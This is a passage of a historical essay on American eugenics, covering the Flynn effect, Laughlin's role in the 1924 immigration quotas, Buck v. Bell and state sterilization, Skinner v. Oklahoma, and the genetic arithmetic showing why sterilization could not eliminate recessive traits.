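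Stronger evidence against the old interpretation of the scores came in 1984, when the political scientist James Flynn collected cases in which the same people had taken an older and a newer IQ test. They scored higher on the older test because it compared them with an earlier sample that had scored lower. Flynn calculated that white Americans had gained nearly fourteen points between 1932 and 1978, about three points a decade. Scores rose similarly in many other countries, and the trend is now called the Flynn effect.

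If scores rose at that rate for a century, the average American of 1918 would have an IQ of about 70 by 2018 standards, close to the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. Half the country cannot have been disabled, and genes change far too slowly to explain the rise. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported in 2018 that Norwegian scores had risen and later fallen even between brothers, so the cause cannot be a change in which families were having children. Differences in upbringing and schooling can therefore produce gaps as large as those Brigham blamed on stock, although the Flynn effect alone cannot show what caused any particular gap.

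Flynn noticed that the gains were especially large on questions that ask people to sort things into abstract categories. He suggested that someone in 1900, asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a modern schoolchild says that both are mammals. People at Ellis Island had also described things by their use, telling Goddard that a horse is to ride, and he had counted this against them.

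### A test for one purpose and a criterion for another

Psychologists call a test valid for a purpose when they have evidence that its scores bear on that purpose. Binet had tried out his scale on normal and backward children in Paris, which was some reason to use it when choosing pupils for special classes. Those trials didn't show whether a Hungarian labourer could earn a living in Ohio, let alone what his grandchildren would be like. Goddard did try to find out how the immigrants he tested had fared. Two years after the tests, his staff looked for fifty of them, found two and heard from three more. All five seemed to be doing well. That sample was too small to prove much, but Goddard needed this kind of evidence before anyone used his scores to turn people away.

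A test can also lose its validity when different people take it. Brigham's main evidence that the Army tests measured inborn ability was that officers outscored draftees with the same amount of education. Bagley replied that the tests might well compare natural ability among men with similar schooling, but would largely measure schooling among men whose schooling differed greatly. Yerkes himself had warned, with a colleague, that the Army test was "not prepared for civilian use". Lippmann proposed designing a separate examination for each job and checking it against success in that job.

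Today there is much better support for the claim that tests do what their makers say. Scores are stable from one occasion to the next, and they predict school results fairly well and job performance less well. Tests can also correct an injustice, as Lippmann accepted when he read Terman's evidence that teachers often misjudged children who were old or young for their grade. Snyderman and Herrnstein, who defended testing, are right that many psychologists of the 1920s rejected Brigham's conclusions, and that critics who blame the whole profession for those conclusions ignore this.

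Clinicians also no longer diagnose intellectual disability from a test score alone, as Goddard did when he classified people as "morons." They now require serious difficulty in everyday life, beginning in childhood, as well as a low score. A man who had crossed an ocean, found work and supported a family would not meet that definition merely because he told a tester that a horse is "to ride."

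## Donors, lobbyists and the 1924 immigration quotas

Charles Davenport could ignore his critics in London because he had rich supporters at home. In 1904 the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research foundation set up by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, began paying for his laboratory of experimental evolution at Cold Spring Harbor. He turned to Mary Harriman, a railroad magnate's widow whose daughter had studied biology at Cold Spring Harbor, to fund the Eugenics Record Office. According to American Heritage's *American Eugenics, an Inspiration to Hitler* (2026), Harriman was the Office's main supporter until 1917, when the Carnegie Institution took over the running costs, and John D. Rockefeller was its second-largest. She gave more than half a million dollars in all, including a $300,000 endowment that went to the Carnegie Institution along with the Office.

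Other donors paid for other parts of the movement. John Harvey Kellogg, a Michigan doctor, organized a national conference on "race betterment" in 1914. The Russell Sage Foundation funded research on "feeblemindedness", and the Rockefeller Foundation later supported eugenic research in Germany.

Davenport argued to his donors that money spent on eugenics would do far more good than money spent on charity, and that whoever gave it would be "the world's wisest philanthropist". Haney (2024), in *Model Heredity*, quotes the historian Mark Largent's view that Davenport saw eugenics as a way to get biologists funding for basic research on heredity and evolution.

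The Office's field workers filled an index with traits such as rebelliousness, nomadism and "missile-throwing". In 1935 a panel appointed by Carnegie concluded that the work had no scientific merit, and Carnegie closed the Office at the end of 1939. The donors don't seem to have dictated the Office's findings, but they paid its staff, one of whom spent much of his time influencing legislation.

### Laughlin's count of the "socially inadequate"

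Harry Laughlin was teaching in Iowa when Davenport hired him in 1910 to run the Office from day to day. He hoped for a society in which parenthood would be "a prize highly sought" rather than a right. He drafted a model sterilization law for the states, and from 1920 he advised the immigration committee of the House of Representatives. Its chairman, Albert Johnson, was a newspaperman from Washington State who had long campaigned against immigration. Johnson gave Laughlin the title of expert eugenics agent and called no other scientific expert when the committee took up post-war controls in 1921. The Eugenics Research Association, in which Laughlin was an officer, later elected Johnson its president.

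*'Not the race of Dante'* (Mezzano, 2009) describes Laughlin's main project, which he called "a study in comparative degeneracy". He wrote to hundreds of prisons, asylums, hospitals and homes for disabled people to ask where their inmates had been born. He then gave each nationality a quota of inmates in proportion to its share of the population, so a nationality with 2 per cent of the population but 3 per cent of the inmates had filled 150 per cent of its quota. He reported that recent immigrants, mostly from southern and eastern Europe, had "a higher percentage of inborn, socially inadequate qualities" than older stocks.

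Laughlin had no evidence for the word "inborn". His categories included tuberculosis and dependence on public support, which poverty and crowded housing could easily explain. Immigrants were also mostly adults, while the native-born population included millions of children, who rarely ended up in prisons or asylums. The economist Joseph Gillman pointed out in 1924 that people in long-settled communities were more likely to look after disabled relatives at home, while a recent arrival might have no family in the country. Return migration may have skewed the figures, because a patient in an asylum could not easily go home. By Laughlin's own count, 9.9 million people arrived in the United States between 1908 and 1923, and 3.5 million left.

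He also compared inmates from about 1921 with the population in the 1910 census. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of Italian-born residents rose by about a fifth, while the number born in Ireland fell by almost a quarter. Using the older census therefore exaggerated the Italian rate, relative to the Irish one, by more than half.

Herbert Jennings, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins University and a former student of Davenport's, was the only professional biologist to contest Laughlin's evidence before the committee. As a young researcher in Naples in 1897, he had called the people there "worthless, dirty, indecent, vicious", as Mezzano found in his letters. But in an article for The Survey in December 1923 and a note in Science the following March, he used Laughlin's figures to compare northwestern with southeastern Europe directly, and concluded that they did not justify favouring one region over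 the other.

Gillman criticized the debate as a whole more harshly, accusing both Laughlin and an opponent of selecting facts to suit what they already believed about race. The committee kept Laughlin as its expert.

### The quota rule and what it did to Italy

Congress first set quotas by nationality in May 1921. Each country's annual quota was 3 per cent of the number of people born there who were living in the United States at the 1910 census. The Immigration Act of 1924 (the Johnson-Reed Act) lowered the rate to 2 per cent and used the 1890 census, taken before most Italians, Poles and Russian Jews had arrived.

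| Italy | 1921 law | 1924 law |
|---|---|---|
| Census used | 1910 | 1890 |
| Residents born in Italy | 1,343,125 | 182,580 |
| Rate | 3 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Result of the rule | 40,294 | 3,652 |
| Official quota | 42,057 | 3,845 |

The official quotas were slightly higher than the simple calculation gives because Italy had gained territory after the First World War, and officials adjusted the census figures to match its new borders.

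Most of the cut in Italy's quota came from changing the census. If Congress had lowered the rate to 2 per cent but kept the 1910 census, the quota would have been about 28,000. Using the 1890 census brought it below 4,000, a fall of 91 per cent from the 1921 quota. The combined quota for Britain and Ireland fell by only 19 per cent, from 77,342 to 62,574. The Act also barred almost all immigration from Asia. From 1929 the government used another formula, based on the supposed national origins of the whole white population, which raised Italy's quota only to 5,802.

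The 1921 law seems to have reduced immigration from southern and eastern Europe substantially, and the 1924 Act reduced it much further. A table that Laughlin submitted to the House committee, in *Europe as an emigrant exporting continent* (1924), shows 921,160 arrivals from southern and eastern Europe and Turkey in the last year before the war and 162,695 in 1922–23. Their share of all immigration fell from 76 to 31 per cent. *Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San, 2025), by contrast, says the 1921 law had "little bite".

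By Laughlin's own theory, birthplace was a crude way to choose ancestors. In the same testimony he complained that American policy was "largely negatively restrictive rather than actively selective", and asked for selection by "high family stock standards". The law Congress passed selected by birthplace, so it could exclude a gifted Sicilian from a gifted family once the quota was full and still admit a mediocre Englishman while places remained. But it served legislators who wanted fewer Italians and Jews, and Laughlin supported it.

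### How much eugenics mattered to Congress

In *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests*, a passage from his book *The Mismeasure of Man*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould (1981) wrote that members of Congress frequently invoked data from the Army's intelligence tests. He thought Congress might never have considered the 1924 law's harsh quotas against southern and eastern Europe without those data and eugenicist propaganda.

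Snyderman and Herrnstein searched the congressional records and contemporary publications and concluded that Congress "took virtually no notice of intelligence testing". They also found that most testers did not see their results as an argument for such a law. There were exceptions. In 1923, for example, the House committee printed a paper by Arthur Sweeney, a doctor who wanted to use mental tests to keep immigrants out. But the committee did not call the leading testers to testify, and Gould probably overstated the tests' influence on the law.

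Eugenics could still have influenced the quotas even if nobody in Congress had read the Army scores. Laughlin was the committee's official expert, and his main evidence was his count of inmates.

The argument against giving eugenics the main credit for the quotas is that efforts to restrict immigration came first. Congress barred Chinese labourers in 1882, the year before Galton coined the word "eugenics". According to King's *A Less Intelligent Class*, the American Protective Association, founded in 1887, claimed more than two million members by the mid-1890s and called for limits on both the number and the type of immigrants. Three Harvard graduates founded the Immigration Restriction League in 1894. Congress passed a literacy test for immigrants in 1897, 1913 and 1915, but a different president vetoed it each time. In 1917, Congress enacted one over another veto.

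The American Federation of Labor supported restriction because it expected immigrants to hold down wages. Unemployment was also high after the war, and people feared foreign radicals. In February 1921 the New York Times warned that the country was importing "the diseases of ignorance and Bolshevism". Congress adopted the first quotas three months later, so it had accepted the principle of limiting Europeans by nationality well before Laughlin presented his survey of institutions in November 1922.

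Eugenics had a better chance of influencing the choice of the 1890 census as the basis for the quotas. The journalist Daniel Okrent's *The Guarded Gate* (2019) traces how upper-class Americans who had spent decades trying to restrict immigration found a respectable scientific argument in eugenics. Mezzano goes further and calls eugenicists' support essential to explaining the 1924 Act. He argues that politicians could easily grasp the idea that "like produces like", while the experimental genetics that had undermined it was known mainly to specialists.

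Some politicians talked this way. In a 1921 magazine article, Calvin Coolidge, who signed the 1924 Act as president, appealed to "biological laws" against mixing certain peoples. *The Rise and Fall of the Immigration Act of 1924*, published by the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours restriction, concedes that the debate turned largely on "often ugly racial rationales".

But a racial argument did not have to be eugenic. David Reed, the Pennsylvania senator after whom the Act is partly named, said that the new immigrants were "untrained in self-government" and that each year's arrivals should be a "miniature America". Someone could hold both views without having heard of Mendel. Ordinary citizens also understood what the choice of census meant. On one page of the Congressional Record (1924), two groups from Minneapolis ask for quotas based on the 1890 census, and a Bohemian fraternal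 society in St. Paul protests against them.

The House passed its bill by 323 votes to 71, and the Senate passed its version by 62 to 6. Given these majorities, Congress would very probably have restricted immigration severely without Laughlin. Eugenics may still have helped persuade Congress to base the quotas on the 1890 census, and members used it to describe a preference for some nationalities as a finding about heredity. Johnson had wanted restriction before he met Laughlin, and appointed him as an expert who could supply a biological reason for it. This was political capture, although Laughlin was a willing partner and gained influence in Washington that his research would not have earned him.

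### What the quotas cost

The quotas did the most harm to people trying to leave Europe in the 1930s. The Migration Policy Institute's *A Century Later, Restrictive 1924 U.S. Immigration Law Has Reverberations in Immigration* notes that the Act shut out most European Jews and other refugees from fascism. Laughlin lobbied against loosening the rules for these refugees. Congress did not abolish the national quotas until 1965.

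Economists have measured a smaller harm from the quotas, the loss to American science. Congress had exempted professors and students from the 1924 quotas, so science should have been one of the areas least affected. Moser and colleagues used the careers of 82,094 scientists in a 1956 directory to work out when the Europeans among them had reached the United States. Until 1924, scientists born in southern and eastern Europe arrived at rates comparable to those from the north and west, but afterward they fell behind. If the earlier ratio had continued, 1,164 more of them would have been working in American science by 1956, or about 38 a year. That total includes an estimated 670 who would have come as students and 122 who would have come as professors.

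The exemptions were narrow. A professor needed two years in the job before applying, and a student could enter "solely for the purpose of study", with no promise of permission to stay. Still, the estimate probably overstates the effect of the quotas alone. The Soviet Union made it very hard for its citizens to leave, regardless of American law. Refugees from Germany after 1933 also increased arrivals from the north and west, which raises the calculated number of expected arrivals from the south and east.

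To find out whether American invention suffered, Moser and colleagues sorted the physical sciences into 646 research fields. In 332 of them, the exposed fields, scientists working in southern and eastern Europe had published before the quotas. The other 314 served as a comparison. Using a method called difference-in-differences, the researchers compared how patenting changed in the two groups after 1924. The groups had followed similar trends until then, but afterwards American scientists produced about 29 per cent fewer patents in the exposed fields, relative to the comparison fields. In fields where most of the earlier researchers had worked in southern and eastern Europe, the gap was 51 per cent.

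To check whether the exposed fields were running out of discoveries, the economists repeated the test on scientists in Canada, which had no quota law, and found no significant overall decline in the same fields. This is useful evidence, but Canada is an imperfect comparison because it also turned away Jewish refugees in the 1930s.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft, *Immigration, Science and Invention* (Moser and San, 2019), put the decline at 68 per cent. It identified exposed fields as those in which immigrant scientists already in America worked, whereas the 2025 paper used the fields in which scientists still in Europe had published. The 2025 paper's conclusion still gives the decline as "roughly two thirds", although its main results show one less than half as large.

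The absent immigrants would have produced only about 6 per cent of the missing patents themselves, and American-born scientists would have produced most of the others. Scientists already working in the United States in the exposed fields patented about 10 per cent less than their colleagues in other fields, even though having fewer rivals for jobs and laboratory space might have helped them. Moser and colleagues think the loss of collaborators explains the decline. Their example is the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. American scientists made up 60 per cent of his new co-authors until the United States refused to readmit him in 1954, and 24 per cent over the next nine years. His exclusion owed more to Cold War suspicion than to the quotas, but it shows how collaborations move when a person cannot travel.

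Losses of this kind probably had only a modest effect on the whole economy. *Immigration, Innovation, and the Geography of Growth* (Arkolakis, Lee and Peters, 2026) estimates from a model that without the restrictions of the 1920s, American income per head would have been 1.7 per cent higher by 2000. The restrictions also do not seem to have brought the gains the unions had hoped for. *Immigration Restrictions and Natives' Intergenerational Mobility* (Feigenbaum, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses the 1940 census to follow white American-born men from the places most affected by the quotas, and finds that as adults they were less likely to have a job and earned lower wages.

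## Compulsory sterilization in the United States and Buck v. Bell, 1907–1942

The immigration quotas could only keep people out. To stop people already in the country from having children, American eugenicists relied first on institutions that separated men from women, and then increasingly on surgery, which was cheaper and allowed institutions to send people home afterward. Surgeons sterilized men by vasectomy, cutting the tubes that carry sperm, and women by salpingectomy, cutting or removing the fallopian tubes.

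Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, and by 1914 twelve states had one. Some eugenicists hoped to sterilize millions of people. The Claude Moore Health Sciences Library quotes a table from the proceedings of the 1914 race-betterment conference, which estimated that the country would have to sterilize about 15 million people, at a rate of 415,000 a year by 1980. *Eugenic Sterilization Laws*, by the legal historian Paul Lombardo, reports that about 3,000 people had been sterilized by 1924, 2,500 of them in California.

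Sterilization laws had met opposition in other states. According to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* (1927), an Oregon referendum on sterilization failed in 1913, and Nebraska's governor vetoed a bill the same year. Courts struck down several of the laws that did pass. *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985), a law review article on the Virginia case, cites decisions on two main grounds. Courts in New Jersey, Michigan and New York found that the laws denied equal protection because they applied to people in institutions but not to similar people outside. Courts in Iowa and Indiana found that the laws denied due process because they lacked procedural safeguards. A legislature could answer the due process objection just by adding hearings. Some judges also doubted the science.

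Harry Laughlin's 1914 model law covered the "socially inadequate", among whom he included blind and deaf people, orphans, tramps and paupers, as well as people labelled insane or feebleminded.

### How Virginia came to pass its Act

Albert Priddy, a doctor, ran the Virginia State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded, near Lynchburg. In 1916 his ally Aubrey Strode, a state senator, amended the Colony's charter to let Priddy and his board give patients whatever "moral, medical and surgical treatment" they thought proper. The amendment did not mention sterilization. Within days after it took effect, Priddy asked to sterilize eight women, and a director named Irving Whitehead recommended that the board agree.

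That autumn the police raided the Richmond home of Willie Mallory while her husband George was away working at a sawmill. Mallory later testified that a doctor asked her whether she could tell if there was salt in bread and whether she could tie her shoes. He then said he couldn't "get that woman in", and a probation officer told him to write that she was unable to control her nerves. Priddy sterilized Mallory and one of her daughters. When George Mallory wrote to demand the return of another daughter and to ask what right Priddy had to operate, Priddy threatened to have him arrested.

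The Mallorys sued. Priddy claimed that Willie Mallory had asked for the operation and would probably have died without it, and the jury found for him. But a Colony director later reported that the judge had warned Priddy not to sterilize anyone else until the law changed. Priddy went on operating and recorded "pelvic disease" as the reason each time.

Priddy now wanted a law that would protect him. A hasty bill failed, and Strode, asked for advice, reported that courts had struck down such laws in other states. In 1923, Virginia was short of money and its governor was pressing the state hospitals to economize. The hospitals' board proposed sterilizing patients so that it could discharge them, and Strode drafted the bill. It passed in March 1924 with two votes against.

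Strode wrote the Virginia law with the earlier defeats in mind. *Chapter 46B of the Code of Virginia § 1095h–m* (1924), reproduced by Encyclopedia Virginia, required a superintendent to petition his institution's board in writing and give the patient at least thirty days' notice of the hearing. If the patient had no guardian, a court would appoint one, and the institution would pay the guardian up to $25. The patient could attend the hearing, have a lawyer, and appeal to two courts. Nobody could operate while an appeal was pending. Strode also left out most of the people on Laughlin's list. To order an operation, the board had to find that the patient was insane, epileptic or mentally defective and "by the laws of heredity" likely to have similarly afflicted children. Another clause protected superintendents who followed the procedure from civil and criminal liability.

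Strode told the Colony's board that he considered the due process problem solved. He was less sure about equal protection, since the Act still applied only to people in institutions, and he advised the board not to sterilize anyone until the courts had ruled.

### Carrie Buck's commitment and trial

The board chose Carrie Buck, who was eighteen, for the test case. She had lived with foster parents, John and Alice Dobbs, in Charlottesville since she was three or four. She became pregnant in the summer of 1923, by her account because the Dobbses' nephew had raped her. The Dobbses petitioned to have her committed as feebleminded. They said they had noticed her mental peculiarity from birth, although they hadn't known her then. A court committed her in January 1924. She gave birth to her daughter Vivian in March, and the Dobbses kept the baby. In June Carrie entered the Colony, where her mother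 Emma was already an inmate.

Carrie Buck's appointed guardian, Robert Shelton, had to find a lawyer for her appeal. He hired Irving Whitehead, who had approved Priddy's first sterilizations as a Colony director. Whitehead was also a boyhood friend of Strode, the Colony's lawyer. When Strode asked Carrie at her hearing whether she had anything to say, she answered that it was "up to my people".

Strode called eleven witnesses at the trial in November 1924. Seven had never met Carrie or would not give an opinion on her mind. One complained that she had written notes to boys at school. The evidence on the third generation concerned Carrie's daughter Vivian, who was less than eight months old. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell*, a social worker thought Vivian had "a look about it that is not quite normal". Arthur Estabrook, who had restudied the Jukes, spent one day interviewing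 and photographing the family and concluded that Carrie, her mother and Vivian were probably the product of a defective strain.

Laughlin gave his opinion in a written deposition without having met any of the Bucks. The New Atlantis (2013) reproduces the version he later printed, which begins by "granting the truth" of facts that Priddy had sent him. Priddy described the Bucks as part of a "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class", but admitted in the same letter that he could not get satisfactory information about them, and he was not sure that Carrie was a Buck.

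Laughlin wrote that when a feebleminded mother has more than one feebleminded child, the evidence against environment as the main cause is overwhelming. But such children usually share a home as well as a mother, so a bad home would produce the same pattern. He also argued that Carrie had moved to a better home at four and had still reached only the sixth grade. But she had been to school for five years, so the sixth grade was the expected level. Laughlin hedged his conclusion, saying that the record of feeblemindedness among her close relatives proved heredity "if true".

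The strongest evidence against Carrie was a mental age of nine on Terman's version of the Binet test, which was low even compared with the Army's average of thirteen. But her school records show that in her last full year a teacher wrote "very good" for her conduct and lessons and recommended her for promotion. She had also sung in church choirs, which would have helped counter the charge of immorality. Whitehead used none of this evidence and called no witnesses.

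Lombardo concludes that Whitehead meant to lose. His best evidence is a meeting in December 1925, after Virginia's highest court had upheld the order. Whitehead appeared with Strode before the Colony's board, his client's opponents, and the two lawyers reported that the case was "in admirable shape" for the Supreme Court. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for that meeting. Strode's motives are less clear. In *Imbeciles*, the journalist Adam Cohen suggests that Strode may have been trying to limit the harm, since his advice delayed sterilizations in Virginia by three years and he showed little enthusiasm for them afterwards. But the delay also protected the superintendents from lawsuits, and Strode had himself presented the evidence against Carrie in court.

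### Holmes's opinion

The Supreme Court upheld the Virginia Act on 2 May 1927 by eight votes to one. Justice Pierce Butler, a Catholic, dissented without giving reasons. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then 86 and one of the country's most admired judges, wrote the opinion, which is only a few paragraphs long.

Holmes first reviewed the procedure and found it scrupulous. On the substance, he argued that since the nation could ask its best citizens to die for it, it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State". He cited Jacobson v. Massachusetts, a 1905 decision upholding compulsory vaccination, as a principle "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". He then wrote the case's best-known sentence, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." No witness had called Carrie or Emma an imbecile, and Priddy had classed both as morons, the grade above imbecile.

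The vaccination argument, which Strode had taken from Laughlin, was weak. The penalty in the Massachusetts law was a five-dollar fine, and a vaccinated person loses nothing permanent. Vaccination also protects people from a disease known to spread, while the Virginia Act relied on a prediction about children not yet conceived. Whitehead objected that a vaccination was nothing like "permanent bodily mutilation" and that competent doctors denied the benefits of sterilization, but he raised both points only in a petition for rehearing, after the Court had ruled.

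Holmes dismissed the equal protection objection as the "usual last resort of constitutional arguments". He wrote that the state could start with the people in its institutions, and that sterilizing and releasing them would make room for others.

The Court refused a rehearing, and on 19 October 1927 John Bell, who had succeeded Priddy at the Colony, sterilized Carrie Buck. She left the next month to work as a family's domestic servant. She later married twice, sang in another church choir and helped a local family care for an elderly person. Lombardo, who interviewed her a month before she died in 1983, describes her as an avid reader who could talk clearly about her childhood. Vivian earned mostly Bs in her first year at school, with an A for conduct, and made the honour roll in 1931. She died of an infection the following year, aged eight. Much less is known about Emma.

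### Why the safeguards failed

Carrie Buck had more formal protection than most people facing sterilization in the 1920s, but every safeguard depended on someone questioning the facts, and nobody involved had both the duty and the wish to do so. The Colony's own board first heard the petition to sterilize her. The Colony also paid her guardian, who hired one of its former directors to defend her.

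The appeals could not correct the trial record. Under the Act, Virginia's highest court decided the case on that record, and Holmes accepted the lower court's findings, writing that the Court could not say "as matter of law" that the grounds for the operation did not exist. A false statement could therefore pass unchecked from one stage to the next. The Dobbses told the commitment hearing that Carrie was feebleminded. Priddy repeated this to Laughlin as fact, and Laughlin cited her commitment as evidence that it was true. Holmes also described Carrie's baby as "an illegitimate feeble minded child", a claim that began as a social worker's remark about the baby's look.

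An honest lawyer could probably have saved Carrie. Lombardo thinks such a lawyer might also have brought down the whole law, but that seems less certain. Priddy had other petitions ready, and the next patient might really have had an intellectual disability. A better defence on the facts would not have helped that person, because the hearing rested on the assumptions that such a condition was hereditary and that the state could sterilize people who had it, and nobody was obliged to call a geneticist who disagreed.

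### More operations, and more of them on women

Cohen reports that 322 people in American institutions were sterilized in 1925. In 1928 and 1929 the total was 2,362, an average of more than three times as many per year. Several states passed new laws, many modelled on Virginia's, and others began to use laws they already had. By 1931 twenty-eight states had a sterilization law. Catholic opposition defeated bills in New Jersey, Colorado and Ohio, and in Kentucky a legislator helped to defeat another by ridiculing it.

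Sterilization also shifted toward women. Men made up about 53 per cent of people legally sterilized up to the end of 1927, but over the next five years 67 per cent of the institutionalized people sterilized were women. Many of these women were poor, and institutions admitted some of them solely to sterilize them and then released them.

California began sterilizing people well before Buck v. Bell and sterilized about 20,000 in all, more than any other state. Cohen attributes this partly to a law that gave inmates no adequate way to challenge an order, but California also had far more people than Virginia, where estimates run from 7,450 to 8,300 sterilizations. Relative to their populations in the 1940 census, both states sterilized about three people per thousand, so Virginia's hearings do not seem to have prevented many sterilizations.

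Most national totals fall between 60,000 and 70,000, including operations after 1945. They differ partly because they cover different years. Cohen counts from 1907 to 1983, while some older figures stop in the 1960s. The sources are also poor. O, in *Revisiting the Three Generations of Imbeciles*, had to take national figures from the Eugenics Record Office and other organizations that promoted sterilization. The early counts also conflict. Encyclopedia Virginia gives 8,515 operations for 1907 to 1927, while Lombardo gives about 3,000 by 1924 and Cohen gives 322 for 1925. The two smaller figures probably leave many out, because otherwise surgeons would have had to perform some 5,000 operations in 1926 and 1927 to reach the larger total. Any count of legal eugenic operations also misses those that doctors recorded as treatment, as Priddy did with his cases of pelvic disease.

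### Release in exchange for an operation

Superintendents seldom needed physical force because they controlled when a patient could leave. At the Colony, Priddy sometimes made sterilization a condition of release. His first candidates in 1916 were women he thought capable of earning a living outside "if thus protected". He testified at Carrie's trial that demand for domestic servants was high enough for him to place about half of his young women of average intelligence with families, if they did not come back pregnant. The Dobbses, too, had told him they would take Carrie back once he had sterilized her.

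A woman in that position might well agree to the operation, or even ask for it. Priddy defended himself by saying that Willie Mallory had requested hers. But her alternative was to stay locked up, away from her children, for as long as he chose, so her agreement couldn't show that she wanted to be sterilized. Staff often didn't tell patients what the operation was, and many later tried to have children and could not understand why they failed.

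The 1924 Act did not require consent, so after Buck v. Bell the hearing was the only obstacle to sterilization. Shelton was the sole guardian for Colony patients for at least ten years, and he often represented as many as twenty-five at one sitting. He had so little to do that he agreed to take less than the legal fee. After release, a sterilized woman had to return each year for a medical examination, and the Colony could take her back at once if anyone complained about her behaviour.

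### Skinner v. Oklahoma

The Supreme Court considered sterilization again in 1942. The United States was then at war with Germany, which had by that time sterilized hundreds of thousands of people under a law that drew on Laughlin's model. The new case concerned a 1935 Oklahoma law that allowed the state to sterilize habitual criminals. Jack Skinner, whom the state sought to sterilize, had stolen chickens at nineteen and later committed two armed robberies.

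All nine justices voted to strike the law down. Justice William Douglas (1942), in *Skinner v. Oklahoma ex rel. Williamson*, described having children as a basic right but decided the case on equal protection. The law covered theft but exempted embezzlement, so a stranger who repeatedly stole $20 from a shop risked sterilization, while a clerk who repeatedly embezzled $20 from it did not. Douglas saw no basis for thinking that only the tendency to steal was hereditary.

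Skinner's lawyers had also argued that science did not support the inheritance of criminal traits, and that the law was a cruel punishment. In the passage reproduced in Teaching Legal History's *Skinner v. Oklahoma ex rel. Williamson* (1942), Douglas declined to rule on either point. This narrow reasoning did not overturn Buck v. Bell, since Virginia's Act did not punish crimes and the distinction between theft and embezzlement did not apply to it.

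Chief Justice Harlan Stone objected instead that Oklahoma had given Skinner no chance to show that his criminal tendencies were not hereditary. The Virginia Act met that standard because it gave every patient a hearing on heredity. Douglas held a similar view. Decades later he told an interviewer that he had thought such laws constitutional as long as they had "very careful procedural safeguards."

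## Why sterilization could not do what its advocates claimed

Stone and Douglas assumed that a careful hearing could identify people who would pass on a defect. Even if every hearing had reached the right answer, and Davenport had been right that a single recessive gene caused feeblemindedness, sterilizing everyone with the condition would have reduced it very slowly. Geneticists had worked out how slowly by 1917, ten years before Buck v. Bell.

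### The arithmetic of a recessive gene

The calculation starts from a rule that the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy and the German doctor Wilhelm Weinberg published independently in 1908. Let q be the recessive variant's share of all the copies of a gene in a population. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a child has a probability q of getting the variant from each parent. A proportion q² of children are therefore affected, 2q(1 − q) are carriers, and the rest have no copy. Hardy (1908) warned that he had considered only the "very simplest hypotheses possible", and that the results would differ if people did not mate at random.

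If a recessive condition affects one person in 100, the frequency of the variant, q, is 0.1. A population of 10,000 then has 100 affected people, 1,800 carriers and 8,100 people without the variant. The affected people have two copies each, 200 in total, and the carriers have one each, 1,800 in total. So 90 per cent of the copies are in people who show no sign of the condition, and sterilizing the affected people doesn't stop those copies from being passed on.

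Now suppose that none of the 100 affected people has children. The other 9,900 people have 19,800 copies of the gene between them, of which 1,800 are the recessive variant, so q falls from 1/10 to 1/11 in one generation. The same reasoning gives 1/12 in the next generation and 1/13 in the one after. In general, if q₀ is the starting value, the value after n generations is q₀/(1 + n·q₀).

| People affected | Generations of complete sterilization | Share of copies in carriers |
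|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 90 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22 | 97 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 99 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 306 | 99.7 per cent |

Progress slows because affected people carry a shrinking share of the remaining copies of the gene. Even these figures are optimistic, since they hold only if the authorities find every affected person before he or she has a child and mutation never produces new copies.

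A dominant gene affects anyone with a single copy, so it has no hidden carriers of this kind. If its effect always appeared before adulthood, sterilization could in principle remove the gene in one generation, apart from new mutations. But a dominant gene that does serious harm early in life is usually rare already, because the people who have it tend to have few children.

### Punnett's 8,000 years and Fisher's 17 per cent

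Edward East, a Harvard geneticist, drew attention to the carriers in his 1917 article "Hidden feeble-mindedness". If 3 people in 1,000 were feebleminded because of a recessive gene, about one person in ten would carry it without showing it. Reginald Punnett, the professor of genetics at Cambridge, took up the subject in the same journal that year, with mathematical help from his friend Hardy. Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021) recount in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* that Punnett estimated it would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years, to reduce the American rate from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The formula gives nearly 300 generations. Punnett was a eugenicist himself, but opponents of sterilization soon quoted his figures in their pamphlets.

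The statistician Ronald Fisher answered Punnett in 1924. He used Punnett's assumptions to calculate how much the number of cases would fall in each generation, instead of how many generations each tenfold fall would take. If there were 100 cases in 10,000 people, sterilizing everyone affected for one generation would reduce the number to 83. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) gives Fisher's exact figure as a reduction of 17.4 per cent, rising to more than 40 per cent after three generations.

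Both men were right, because both sets of figures come from the same formula. The number of cases depends on the square of q, so when q falls by 9 per cent, from 1/10 to 1/11, cases fall by about 17 per cent. Each later generation of sterilization brings a smaller percentage reduction. Once only one person in 10,000 is affected, another generation of complete sterilization reduces cases by just 2 per cent. Punnett's table would discourage anyone hoping to eliminate the condition, but Fisher's figures could still encourage someone who wanted fewer cases in the next generation.

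Fisher's percentage also depended on how common the condition was. He calculated that with 30 cases in 10,000, the number of cases would still fall by over 11 per cent in the first generation, though the formula gives about 10. For a condition that affects one person in 50,000, the fall is less than 1 per cent. The Eugenics Society, which was campaigning to legalize voluntary sterilization in Britain, ignored this. In a letter to The Lancet in 1930, Fisher and other members claimed the 17 per cent reduction "even on the most unfavourable genetic and social assumptions".

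Fisher had a better argument against Punnett's assumption of random mating. With one person in 100 affected, an affected person who chose a partner at random would on average have one affected child in ten, while two affected parents would have only affected children. If affected people often married each other, more of the next generation's cases would come from parents whom sterilization could reach, and it would reduce cases by more than 17 per cent. A medical address of 1929, *The Duty of Medicine to the Race*, credits Fisher with expecting a fall of one-third, which may allow for such marriages.

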